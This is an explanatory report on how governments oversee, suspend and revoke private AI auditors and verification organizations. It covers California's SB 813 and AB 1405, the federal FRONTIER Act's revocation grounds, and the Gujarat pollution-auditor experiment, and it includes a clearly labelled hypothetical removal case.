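# Oversight and removal of private AI verification organizations after appointment

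## What AI verification organizations do and what it means to remove one

An AI verification organization is a private body that checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against a set of requirements and reports whether the system meets them. Some governments now give such bodies an official status, which they can also take away. In September 2026, California adopted a framework for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed IVOs. All of these bodies are verifiers, even if statutes call them something else.

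In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier's job as reviewing the evidence, running or supervising tests, and issuing a finding, favorable or not, with reasons. In their design, the finding covers one version of a system in one setting. If the developer updates the model, or a customer puts it to a new use, someone has to review it again. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside verifier. So a verifier that loses its status leaves behind narrow findings, some already out of date and some that people still rely on.

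### Why governments turn to private verifiers

The fullest argument comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. The paper describes two shortages. The first is technical, because legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad aims into engineering requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. The second is democratic, because industry bodies can write those requirements but lack democratic accountability. Hadfield and Clark's example is an international standards document that treats bias in AI largely as a matter of statistical measures, whereas courts and regulators, who answer to the public, handle discrimination through legal judgment about intent and unequal effects.

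A further reason to use private verification organizations is that government agencies may lack the money to do the checks. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Congress left the agency short of funds and running on outdated computer systems, even though the controls had support from both parties. Leaving the checks to the developers has a drawback too. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that the public sees only what the companies choose to disclose, and cannot tell a careful developer from a mediocre one.

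Private verification is meant to fill the gap, and it involves three parties. The appointing body, usually a government agency, decides who may act as a verifier. The verifier checks a company's system or controls, and that company, the client, usually pays for the work. The appointing body can take away the verifier's status and the client can take away its income, so both have power over the verifier.

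Government must still supervise the verifiers. Hadfield and Clark concede that an agency needs its own technical staff and a proper budget to judge whether verifiers are any good. They cite two failures of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check that work.

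### From regulatory markets to IVOs

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, who would compete for their business. Clark and Hadfield distinguished this from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, would set the outcomes that the oversight must achieve. The proposal first circulated in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI.

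The later version, published in a law journal in 2026, covers discipline in more detail. Clients choose their regulator and may switch. Regulators compete on cost and efficiency but in principle not on rigor, because each must show that it achieves the outcomes the government requires to keep its license. Those that fail risk having the license "suspended, conditioned, or revoked". Hadfield and Clark add that this threat must be realistic, which requires officials who can measure results, several regulators in each field, low switching costs, and possibly a cap on any one regulator's market share. An agency can therefore realistically remove a verifier only when others can absorb its clients. Hadfield and Clark admit that the market may not support enough regulators for that where two or three companies build a given type of AI. Frontier AI, the most capable end of the field, is close to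 this case.

Under Ball's scheme, developers could choose to be certified by a private body, and in return they would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for damages) over other people's misuse of their models. A government commission would license the private bodies, periodically audit and relicense them, and revoke the license of any that behaved negligently, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations.

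Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that has done most to promote the IVO model. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, and Fathom (2026) says it sponsored SB 813, the California law on IVOs. Under the model, as Fathom describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets safety outcomes, licensed experts compete to verify them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and some legal clarity.

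Verification would be compulsory under the 2019 plan, so a client whose verifier lost its license would need another one to stay within the law. Under Fathom's version, verification would be voluntary, and the client could keep selling its product, but it would stand to lose a seal of approval and any legal protection that came with it.

### The client pays and the public cannot see

A company that hires its own verifier can look for a lenient one, and a verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before 2008, when a bank could take a package of mortgages to another agency if the first didn't give it the top rating.

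In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this matters in practice in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay an auditor every year. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the pollution readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

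The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. For a random half, the researchers and the state regulator changed the terms:

- they assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant could not dismiss;
- they paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool;
- they sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

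At plants left on the old terms, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading within the legal limit. Auditors on the new terms were 80% less likely to file such a report, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

Gujarat already had strict rules for auditors, who needed recertification every two years and could lose certification for filing inaccurate reports. These rules did little because the regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review. Some auditors worked under the old and new terms at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. Replacing a bad auditor with another on the old terms would therefore probably have changed very little.

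The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown. Also, a second team can measure the same chimney again, but Kalkar and colleagues write that no validated test exists for many questions about AI systems. A repeat check that disagreed with the first might therefore prove nothing about the verifier's honesty.

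The dependence on clients' money is already visible in AI. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face using credits that OpenAI had paid for. The model usage cost $400,000. This shows that the work is expensive and that OpenAI has the means to fund it, but not that METR went easy on anyone.

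Outsiders can rarely judge a verifier's result themselves, because the full report may contain trade secrets and security details. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the client and the oversight body, and give the public a structured statement of what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limits. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the appointing body as almost the only party able to notice a pattern of lenient findings. They would also stop companies from paying their verifiers directly. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would pick and pay the verifier. AI Frontiers instead favors compulsory liability insurance, on the theory that insurers will assess risk honestly if their own capital is at stake.

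### Oversight, removal and the other ways out

Oversight means routinely checking how a verifier performs, through inspections, complaints and the verifier's own reports. Removal changes the verifier's legal status. A regime can have either without the other. For example, Gujarat had the power to remove auditors but hardly looked at their work.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a graduated system that connects the two. The oversight body would examine a random sample of engagements, along with high-consequence ones and any that drew a credible complaint. It would then accept the work, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. For small faults, it would set a deadline for correction. If a conclusion was unsupported, the verifier would have to redo the analysis or do more testing at its own expense. For serious or repeated faults, the verifier would get no new assignments and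 would face a review of its status. Revocation is the most severe response, but a verifier can also leave in other ways.

| Way out | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry without renewal | Appointing body, or a verifier that does not reapply | Status ends on a known date |
| Narrowed scope | Appointing body | Verifier keeps its status for some kinds of work only |
| Suspension | Appointing body | Status stops until the verifier corrects the fault |
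| Revocation | Appointing body | Status ends permanently |
| Resignation | Verifier | Verifier gives up its status or leaves a client |
| Dismissal | Client | Verifier loses the job and keeps its status |

Letting a verifier's appointment expire is the gentlest way for an agency to remove it, and the agency may not have to prove misconduct. An early draft of SB 813 set three-year terms, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. But a verifier that goes wrong in its first month could then keep working for almost three years unless the agency also has a faster way to stop it.

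Narrowing a verifier's scope makes sense only if the original appointment had limits. Kalkar and colleagues recommend such limits, so that a verifier approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess a company's cyber capabilities. An agency could then withdraw approval for the category where the work was poor and leave the rest in place.

Resignation and dismissal are easier to miss. A verifier under investigation might give up its license before the agency reaches a finding, and the public record would then show a voluntary departure unless the rules let the inquiry continue. Critics of the payment system worry most about dismissal by the client, because the client can use it to punish a verifier for being strict, and the appointing body may never learn why the contract ended. Contracts can guard against this. For example, Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews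 the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust, and separate trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends.

### Recourse for the verifier, the client and the injured person

A verifier facing removal will want to know the charge, answer it and appeal to someone who did not bring it. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees, as a private body with published criteria and formal appeals. A private appointing body also faces a legal risk in the United States. According to Reason Foundation, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 against FINRA, the private organization that polices stockbrokers, in a case about expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight. An expelled verifier could try a similar argument.

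Removing a verifier can harm a client that has done nothing wrong. Under Gujarat's rules, when an auditor lost certification for inaccurate reports, the regulator could also void the reports that auditor had written for other plants. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. On paper, a false reading at one plant could therefore put another plant in serious trouble. Such a client needs time, a list of other verifiers with room for new work, and a rule on whether its old certificate still counts. Kalkar and colleagues describe an arbitrator for disputes over access and a panel of other verifiers for contested findings, but these procedures assume the verifier is still in place.

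The person harmed by a system that a verifier wrongly cleared has the weakest position of the three. Complaining to the appointing body may help to remove the verifier, but it brings no compensation. The certificate may make it harder to sue the developer. Under Ball's proposal, a certified developer is protected from claims over misuse by others unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Suing the verifier may also fail. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have given IVOs immunity except for willful misconduct. A law that combined the two protections could leave an injured person with nobody to sue, even if everyone agreed that the certificate was wrong.

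Ball replies that judges and juries are badly placed to write safety standards for a general-purpose technology, and that makers of such technologies are seldom held liable for their customers' crimes. This is a fair argument for shielding a careful developer, but a much weaker one for shielding a careless verifier, because the verifier's competence was the justification for protecting the developer.

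### Five questions for every case

Verifiers of many kinds have lost their status in other industries, under very different rules. Five questions make the cases comparable.

1. **Who watches the verifier?** It may be a public agency, a private accreditor or the client itself, and the watcher needs the access, staff and money to find faults.
2. **On what grounds can it lose its status?** Negligence, a conflict of interest and outdated methods call for different proof.
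3. **What steps come first?** These include notice, a chance to correct the fault, a hearing and an appeal, as well as any power to suspend the verifier in the meantime.
4. **What happens to its past work?** Old certificates may stand, lapse after a transition period, go to another verifier for review or become void at once.
5. **Who takes over?** Somebody has to serve the clients left behind, and in a field with very few qualified verifiers there may be no one ready to do it.

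## California's 2026 laws on AI verifiers and auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI verifiers on September 9, 2026. SB 813 (Chapter 179) covers independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 (Chapter 178) covers the wider group of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency makes the appointments under both laws. A verifier can therefore hold both kinds of status, and it may lose one and keep the other.

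AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registration from January 1, 2029. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Designation as an IVO under SB 813 recognizes expertise, and an auditor earns it by showing the agency that it can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods for doing so. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

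AB 1405 does not require the agency to test auditors before registering them, so the agency may not learn that an auditor is incompetent until the auditor has started selling reports. An applicant files its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that refers to the auditing standards it uses. The agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement.

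SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. In early December 2026, the agency therefore had no duties under it yet. Its tasks will include convening working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no separate date for their first meeting.

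### How an IVO can lose its designation

SB 813 leaves the removal process for the agency to write. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend or terminate a designation. Under those procedures the agency must be able to consider six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentation in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures;
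- conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

None of these leads automatically to a penalty. The agency could find a serious conflict of interest and leave the designation in place, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make revocation mandatory after certain findings. SB 813 also sets no standard of proof or response deadline and gives the IVO no right to a hearing. The agency can add all three, but the bill requires it to publish only its "requirements or criteria". The June 2026 version would have required it to publish its procedures too. Other state law may still require this.

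The conflict-of-interest rule allows the usual arrangement, in which the company being assessed pays the IVO. The IVO may charge a reasonable market rate, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable finding, but the company can still hire a different IVO the next year. Clients' power to switch auditors was the problem with pollution auditing in Gujarat.

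Each IVO must send an annual report to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods, describes changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence, and updates the information in its application. The IVO may redact information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction in any published version, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 813 does not expressly give the agency a right to see that information.

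The report does not have to include assessment results, so an IVO could file a complete report without revealing that it had cleared every client. The January 2026 version would have required aggregate results and an account of whether developers had made the fixes that the IVO prescribed. This information would have helped the agency spot a lenient verifier, and the enacted law has no substitute for it.

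### How an auditor comes off the registry

AB 1405 is more specific about procedure. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the law, and section 11549.84 contains the following steps:

1. Someone reports a violation. The agency must set up a channel for this on its website, open to "natural persons", so a client company would need one of its staff to file the report.
2. The agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. It may also decide not to.
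3. If it intends to remove the auditor, it must send written notice of the reasons.
4. The auditor gets a reasonable opportunity to cure the violation or contest the removal, in a manner that the agency prescribes.
5. The agency may then remove the auditor from the registry. A violation is also grounds for referring the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority.

Any violation of AB 1405, however small, is a ground for removal. An auditor could lose its registration for leaving its registration number off an advertisement, as well as for inventing test results. The law sets no fines or lesser sanctions, so the chance to cure will probably have to be the remedy for minor violations. It is less clear how it applies to serious ones, since an auditor cannot take back a false report that a client has already shown to its customers.

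The independence rules are likely to produce harder cases. An auditor may not assess its own work or assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Nobody on the audit may seek or negotiate a job with the client during the audit. The 2025 version would also have barred the auditor from accepting employment with the client for 12 months afterwards, but the Legislature dropped that ban. An auditor can now join a company the month after clearing it, provided that the job talks began after the audit ended.

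The process starts with a complaint. AB 1405 does not require the agency to inspect auditors or sample their work, though Kalkar and colleagues recommend this. The audit report goes to the client, who has little reason to complain that it was too lenient, so the auditor's own employees are the most valuable source of information. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is breaking the law, it may not stop them, by employment contract or otherwise, from reporting this to the Attorney General, to the Labor Commissioner or through the agency's website. It also may not retaliate. The text does not mention contractors or the client's staff, who might know just as much.

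The agency must keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and must share them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. It does not have to publish them, so a company could hire an auditor from the registry without knowing that the auditor has unresolved reports against it.

AB 1405 treats accountants differently from other auditors. A licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its profession's standards is considered to meet the law's independence rules. It is also considered to meet the rules on audit reports if its report covers the required subjects. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it must notify the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy in writing. The Board then investigates under its existing powers and reports its findings and any action it took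 to the agency.

In 2025 the Board warned that the bill could lead to overlapping responsibilities and extra cost, as the Senate Committee on Appropriations reported in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The separate route for accountants may reduce the overlap. However, the agency's general power to investigate has an exception for accountants, and the Board becomes involved only after the agency "determines" that a violation has occurred. AB 1405 does not explain how the agency is to determine this without investigating, or specify whether it can strike an accountant from the registry after the Board has finished. A technology firm and an accounting firm could face different investigators and penalties for the same violation.

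### From fixed terms and stated grounds to agency procedures

SB 813 looked quite different when lawmakers first debated it. The version of March 2025 called the verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and the Attorney General would have designated them for three years at a time. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General could revoke a designation early on any of five grounds:

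- the verifier's plan, submitted with its application, was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the verifier systematically failed to follow the plan;
- a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- advances in technology had made its methods obsolete;
- a system it had certified caused significant harm.

A coalition of advocacy groups argued that words such as "materially", "systematically" and "significant" in this list of grounds restricted the Attorney General, because a verifier could mislead in minor ways or occasionally ignore its plan and still keep its status. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that "significant harm" had no objective meaning. The committee itself criticized the bill for having no specific provision for monitoring whether any of the grounds existed, apart from the verifier's audit of itself and its annual report.

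| Version of SB 813 | Appointing body | Term | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Three years | Revocation on five stated grounds |
| January 2026 | New state commission | Three years | Revocation on nearly the same grounds |
| June 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a commission's criteria | None stated | Commission writes procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration |
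| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | None stated | Agency writes procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation |

The commission first appeared in the amendments of January 5, 2026, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes in *SB 813* (2026). That version kept the three-year term but usefully narrowed the grounds for removal. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that harm would count only if it was of the type the IVO was designated to verify. For example, a cybersecurity verifier would not have lost its status because a chatbot gave bad medical advice.

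By June the bill had changed again. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a seven-member commission that would write two levels of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. IVOs would be "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system went well beyond the minimum. This version dropped the three-year term and the five grounds. Instead, the commission would write procedures for suspending or terminating the registration of AI auditors. The bill would take effect only if AB 1405 also passed. Later amendments removed the commission and the link to AB 1405 from the bill, applied the procedures to IVO designations instead of auditor registrations, and added cybersecurity lapses and false applications to the matters for consideration.

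Removing the three-year term is probably the most important of these changes. Under the earlier versions, a weak verifier would have had to reapply and persuade the state to renew its designation. Now it keeps its designation until the agency shows grounds for revoking it. The agency might still set a term in its application rules, although SB 813 does not mention one.

The list also no longer includes obsolete methods or harm from a certified system. The agency can still treat obsolete methods as a question of competence. Dropping harm is defensible, since an accident that nobody foresaw can follow a careful audit. But a serious accident is an obvious reason to re-examine the verifier, and SB 813 no longer prompts the agency to do so.

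The protection for developers shrank over the same period. In March 2025, the bill made certification a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. The advocacy groups pointed out that a developer would have kept this defense even while the Attorney General was removing the verifier that had certified it. By May, the defense had become a presumption of reasonable care that a plaintiff could rebut, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the enacted law, an audit performed in accordance with a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A court can therefore give an audit some weight and also hear evidence that the auditor later lost its status.

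### Objections, replies and the agency's budget

The main objection to AB 1405 was that California would be regulating a profession that barely existed. In 2025 the Chamber and its allies called the bill premature because there were no comprehensive standards or qualified auditors. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, made the same point in *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It added that state-specific standards would undermine the international ones already being developed. BSA preferred impact assessments, in which companies examine the risks of their own systems, because companies already use them in areas such as privacy.

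Supporters draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the lack of reliable standards for who may test AI becomes harder to defend as systems grow more capable. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, compared AI audits with financial audits, which make capital markets more transparent. In a letter against the bill, the Chamber and its allies had written that auditors should face reputational and legal consequences for misconduct. The committee used that argument against them, concluding that the main obstacle to AI auditing was the lack of a framework for choosing auditors and holding them accountable.

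The supporters have the stronger argument on the registry, because somebody has to be able to exclude dishonest auditors before companies depend on them. BSA's alternative, impact assessments, leaves companies to check themselves. But the opponents are right that missing standards will weaken enforcement. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" only to the extent that appropriate standards are available. Where there are none, the agency will find it hard to prove that an auditor fell short. SB 813 partly addresses the complaint about state-specific rules, since the agency must consider existing national and international standards and align its procedures and criteria with them where practicable.

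In 2026 the Chamber criticized the proposed commission, arguing that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking process, with public comment and court review. The Legislature replaced the commission with an existing agency, advised by working groups. AB 1405 allows the agency to adopt regulations through the normal process, but the enacted SB 813 does not mention that process, which the Assembly committee had suggested using.

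A lack of funding may limit oversight as much as any gap in the legislative text. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, the Government Operations Agency estimated in August 2025 that AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year for a public enrollment and complaints system, staff, maintenance, complaint handling, and enforcement. The bill stalled in committee on August 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and returned in a different form in 2026.

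The estimate is only a rough guide. The 2025 version allowed people to report misconduct but had no clause on investigating or removing an auditor. Contested removals would add work for investigators and lawyers. The agency can charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running the system, but there may be few auditors to share that cost. If 50 registered and their fees had to raise $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. That would drive away small nonprofits and leave fewer verifiers to replace a bad one. Lower fees would avoid this, but the agency would need money from the state's general budget.

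### An invented removal, from 2028 to 2030

Suppose a fictional verifier called Halyard, which is not an accounting firm, holds both kinds of status. All dates in this example are assumed except the laws' deadlines.

| Date | Event | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the agency's IVO criteria and removal procedures | SB 813 |
| March 1, 2028 | Agency designates Halyard as an IVO | SB 813 |
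| January 1, 2029 | Ban on unregistered covered audits begins; Halyard has registered | AB 1405 |
| March 1, 2029 | Halyard files its first annual report, which describes its methods | SB 813 |
| April 10, 2029 | Halyard approves a chatbot company's controls after skipping half the tests listed in its report | Breach of AB 1405's audit rules |
| May 14, 2029 | A Halyard employee reports this on the agency's website | AB 1405 bars retaliation |
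| June 4, 2029 | Agency opens an investigation | AB 1405 permits this but does not require it |
| September 10, 2029 | Agency sends written notice of the reasons for removal | AB 1405 |
| October 10, 2029 | Halyard's time to cure or contest ends | AB 1405 requires a "reasonable" opportunity; the 30 days are assumed |
| November 15, 2029 | Agency removes Halyard from the registry and refers the case to the Attorney General | AB 1405 |
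| January 20, 2030 | Agency terminates Halyard's IVO designation | Procedures written under SB 813 |

Halyard could keep selling covered audits for six months after the employee's report, because AB 1405 has no emergency suspension and the agency must give notice and a chance to respond before it removes anyone. SB 813 allows an IVO's designation to be suspended, and the agency could write a procedure for immediate suspension in urgent cases, but Halyard would still be a registered auditor. The agency might try to create an emergency suspension from the registry by regulation, but an auditor could argue that this would evade the notice requirement.

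Halyard might also leave before the agency could remove it. Registration involves an annual fee, and in AB 1405 both the power to investigate and the grounds for removal refer to a "registered AI auditor". If Halyard let its registration lapse in August, it could claim that the agency could no longer investigate it. Neither law addresses this situation, and neither bars a removed verifier from applying again.

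Halyard's status is least clear between November 15 and January 20, when it is off the registry but still has its IVO designation. SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. Since Halyard can no longer lawfully conduct covered audits, one could argue that its designation ended automatically on November 15.

A good argument against this is that SB 813 does not require an IVO to audit compliance with state law "in order to register with the agency". An IVO might therefore only test models for dangerous capabilities and never need registration under AB 1405. In that case, losing the registration would not affect its designation. The drafting history weakens this argument somewhat. An earlier version called IVOs "registered", and the Legislature may have overlooked this clause when it changed the word to "designated"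 in most places. The agency could settle the matter by making registration a condition of designation for any IVO that performs covered audits.

Neither law has a rule on Halyard's past audits. The chatbot company holds a report with a false signed statement that Halyard followed AB 1405, while Halyard's other clients hold reports that may be sound. The agency has no express power to cancel any of these reports and no duty to warn the clients, and neither law provides a transition period. EU law, by contrast, has transition rules for certificates from a removed verifier. Someone suing the chatbot company could argue that the audit deserves no weight because it did not follow the required standard, but a customer who only read the report would have no way of knowing about the problem.

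For now, losing an auditor would have few legal consequences for its clients. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that no bill requiring independent audits of AI systems had become law in California, so a company without a valid audit would usually lose only a selling point and some evidence for court. But two bills on companion chatbots that were then moving through the Legislature included annual audit requirements. Under such a requirement, a client that lost its auditor in November could miss its own deadline.

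That client would have to find a replacement by itself. The agency does not have to appoint one, keep a list of auditors with spare capacity, or arrange for Halyard to hand over its files. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have let an auditor share confidential client information under a nondisclosure agreement when selling its practice to another auditor, but the Legislature removed this provision along with the confidentiality rules. A registered auditor must keep its working papers for ten years, but the law does not make clear whether this duty continues after removal. There may also be very few IVOs. In 2025 the bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify, and named itself as one of them.

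### Which court review applies

Halyard could challenge its removal in court, but neither law states how. California's Code of Civil Procedure provides two routes, which differ in how closely a judge examines the agency's decision.

Section 1094.5 applies when the law requires the agency to hold a hearing, take evidence and decide the facts. The judge reviews whether the agency acted within its powers, gave a fair hearing and had evidence for its findings. In cases about losing an existing professional license, California judges generally weigh the evidence themselves instead of deferring to the agency. The judge may suspend the decision during the case unless this would be against the public interest.

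Section 1085 covers decisions for which the law requires no such hearing. In these cases, the judge mainly asks whether the agency broke a clear legal duty or acted arbitrarily, so the verifier usually has a much harder time winning.

AB 1405 could fall under either section. A "reasonable opportunity to cure or contest" might mean a hearing with witnesses or just a letter and a reply. If the agency's regulations require a hearing, section 1094.5 is the likely route. SB 813 contains no right to contest anything, so review of a lost designation depends even more on the agency's procedures. Until those procedures exist, a removed verifier would be wise to plead both sections.

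Section 1085 may also help people who want the agency to do more, because it lets a court order an agency to perform a legally required duty. If the agency had no suspension and termination procedures by January 1, 2028, someone with a sufficient interest could ask for such an order. The employee who reported Halyard would have a much weaker case if the agency had ignored the report, because under AB 1405 the agency "may" investigate but does not have to.

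## The FRONTIER Act and state licensing bills

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would leave less discretion over removal than California's SB 813. A federal official would have to revoke an IVO's license after making any of six findings. Because the largest developers would need an IVO, a revocation could put a developer in breach of federal law through no fault of its own.

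Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. BillTrack50 lists three sponsors from each party. One of them, Scott Franklin of Florida, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI, which would almost certainly have to hire an IVO, supports the plan for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

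The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, had pressed for a committee session that month to amend the bill and vote on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

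### Who needs an IVO and who licenses it

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets different duties for developers of different sizes. A "very large frontier developer" is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period. It must retain a licensed IVO to continually assess how well it controls catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

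A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs and have 180 days from enactment to write the regulations. Each applicant must submit a plan that describes its tests and methods, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, how it will keep up with the technology, and which staff and subcontractors it will use. To grant a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. When considering removal, the Under Secretary can compare what the IVO did with what it promised in the plan.

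The Under Secretary would also know more about the verifiers' work than California's agency will. An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The Under Secretary can ask for the unredacted report and its supporting material, and can order a further assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The bill does not require a different IVO to do the further assessment, although one by the same firm would do little to confirm the findings.

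Separately, companies with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years must hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own published safety framework. This auditor needs "demonstrated competence" but no license. The audit requirement also applies to the very large developers, so a verifier that had lost its IVO license could apparently keep selling compliance audits to the same client.

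### The six findings that require revocation

Section 3(c)(2)(C) instructs the Under Secretary to write regulations under which each of these findings leads to revocation:

1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its ability to do its job.
3. A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models that it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.
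5. Advances in technology have made its methods obsolete.
6. It has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5, the part of the bill on independent verification.

The list is a minimum, and the Under Secretary could add to it. Five of the six grounds closely follow ones that California considered and then dropped from SB 813. The sixth, failure to comply with section 5, is new, and it is potentially the harshest because the breach does not have to be material. For example, an IVO has seven days to give its opinion on a developer's proposed fixes. Under a literal reading of the bill, it would lose its license for sending that opinion on the eighth day. The regulations might define "failed to comply" more sensibly, but they could not drop it from the list.

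The finding on obsolete methods does not require misconduct. An IVO could follow its approved plan perfectly and still lose its license because its tests no longer work on more advanced models. Removing it is reasonable, since such tests protect nobody, but revoking its whole license is less so. Its methods might be out of date for cyberattacks but still good for biological weapons, and the bill has no provision for withdrawing part of a license.

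Under the bill's definition, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. The Under Secretary could therefore make the finding on failed models before anything had gone wrong, if the safeguards were too weak for the risk. A disaster would not by itself justify the finding, because a small and acceptable risk sometimes materializes. In practice, though, an official would find it very hard to tell the public after a disaster that the risk had been acceptable.

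The drafting is also inconsistent. The finding concerns models "verified by the IVO", but section 5 has IVOs assess a developer's framework, governance and risk controls, and never defines what it means to verify a model. An IVO facing revocation could argue that it had not verified the model in question. The regulations would need to define when a model counts as verified.

### The defense for an IVO that gave warning

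An IVO has a defense only against the finding on failed models. To use it, the IVO must show that it identified the fault in a report and recommended adequate corrective actions. It must also show that the failure resulted from the developer's refusal or neglect to carry them out, and not from any deficiency in its own work.

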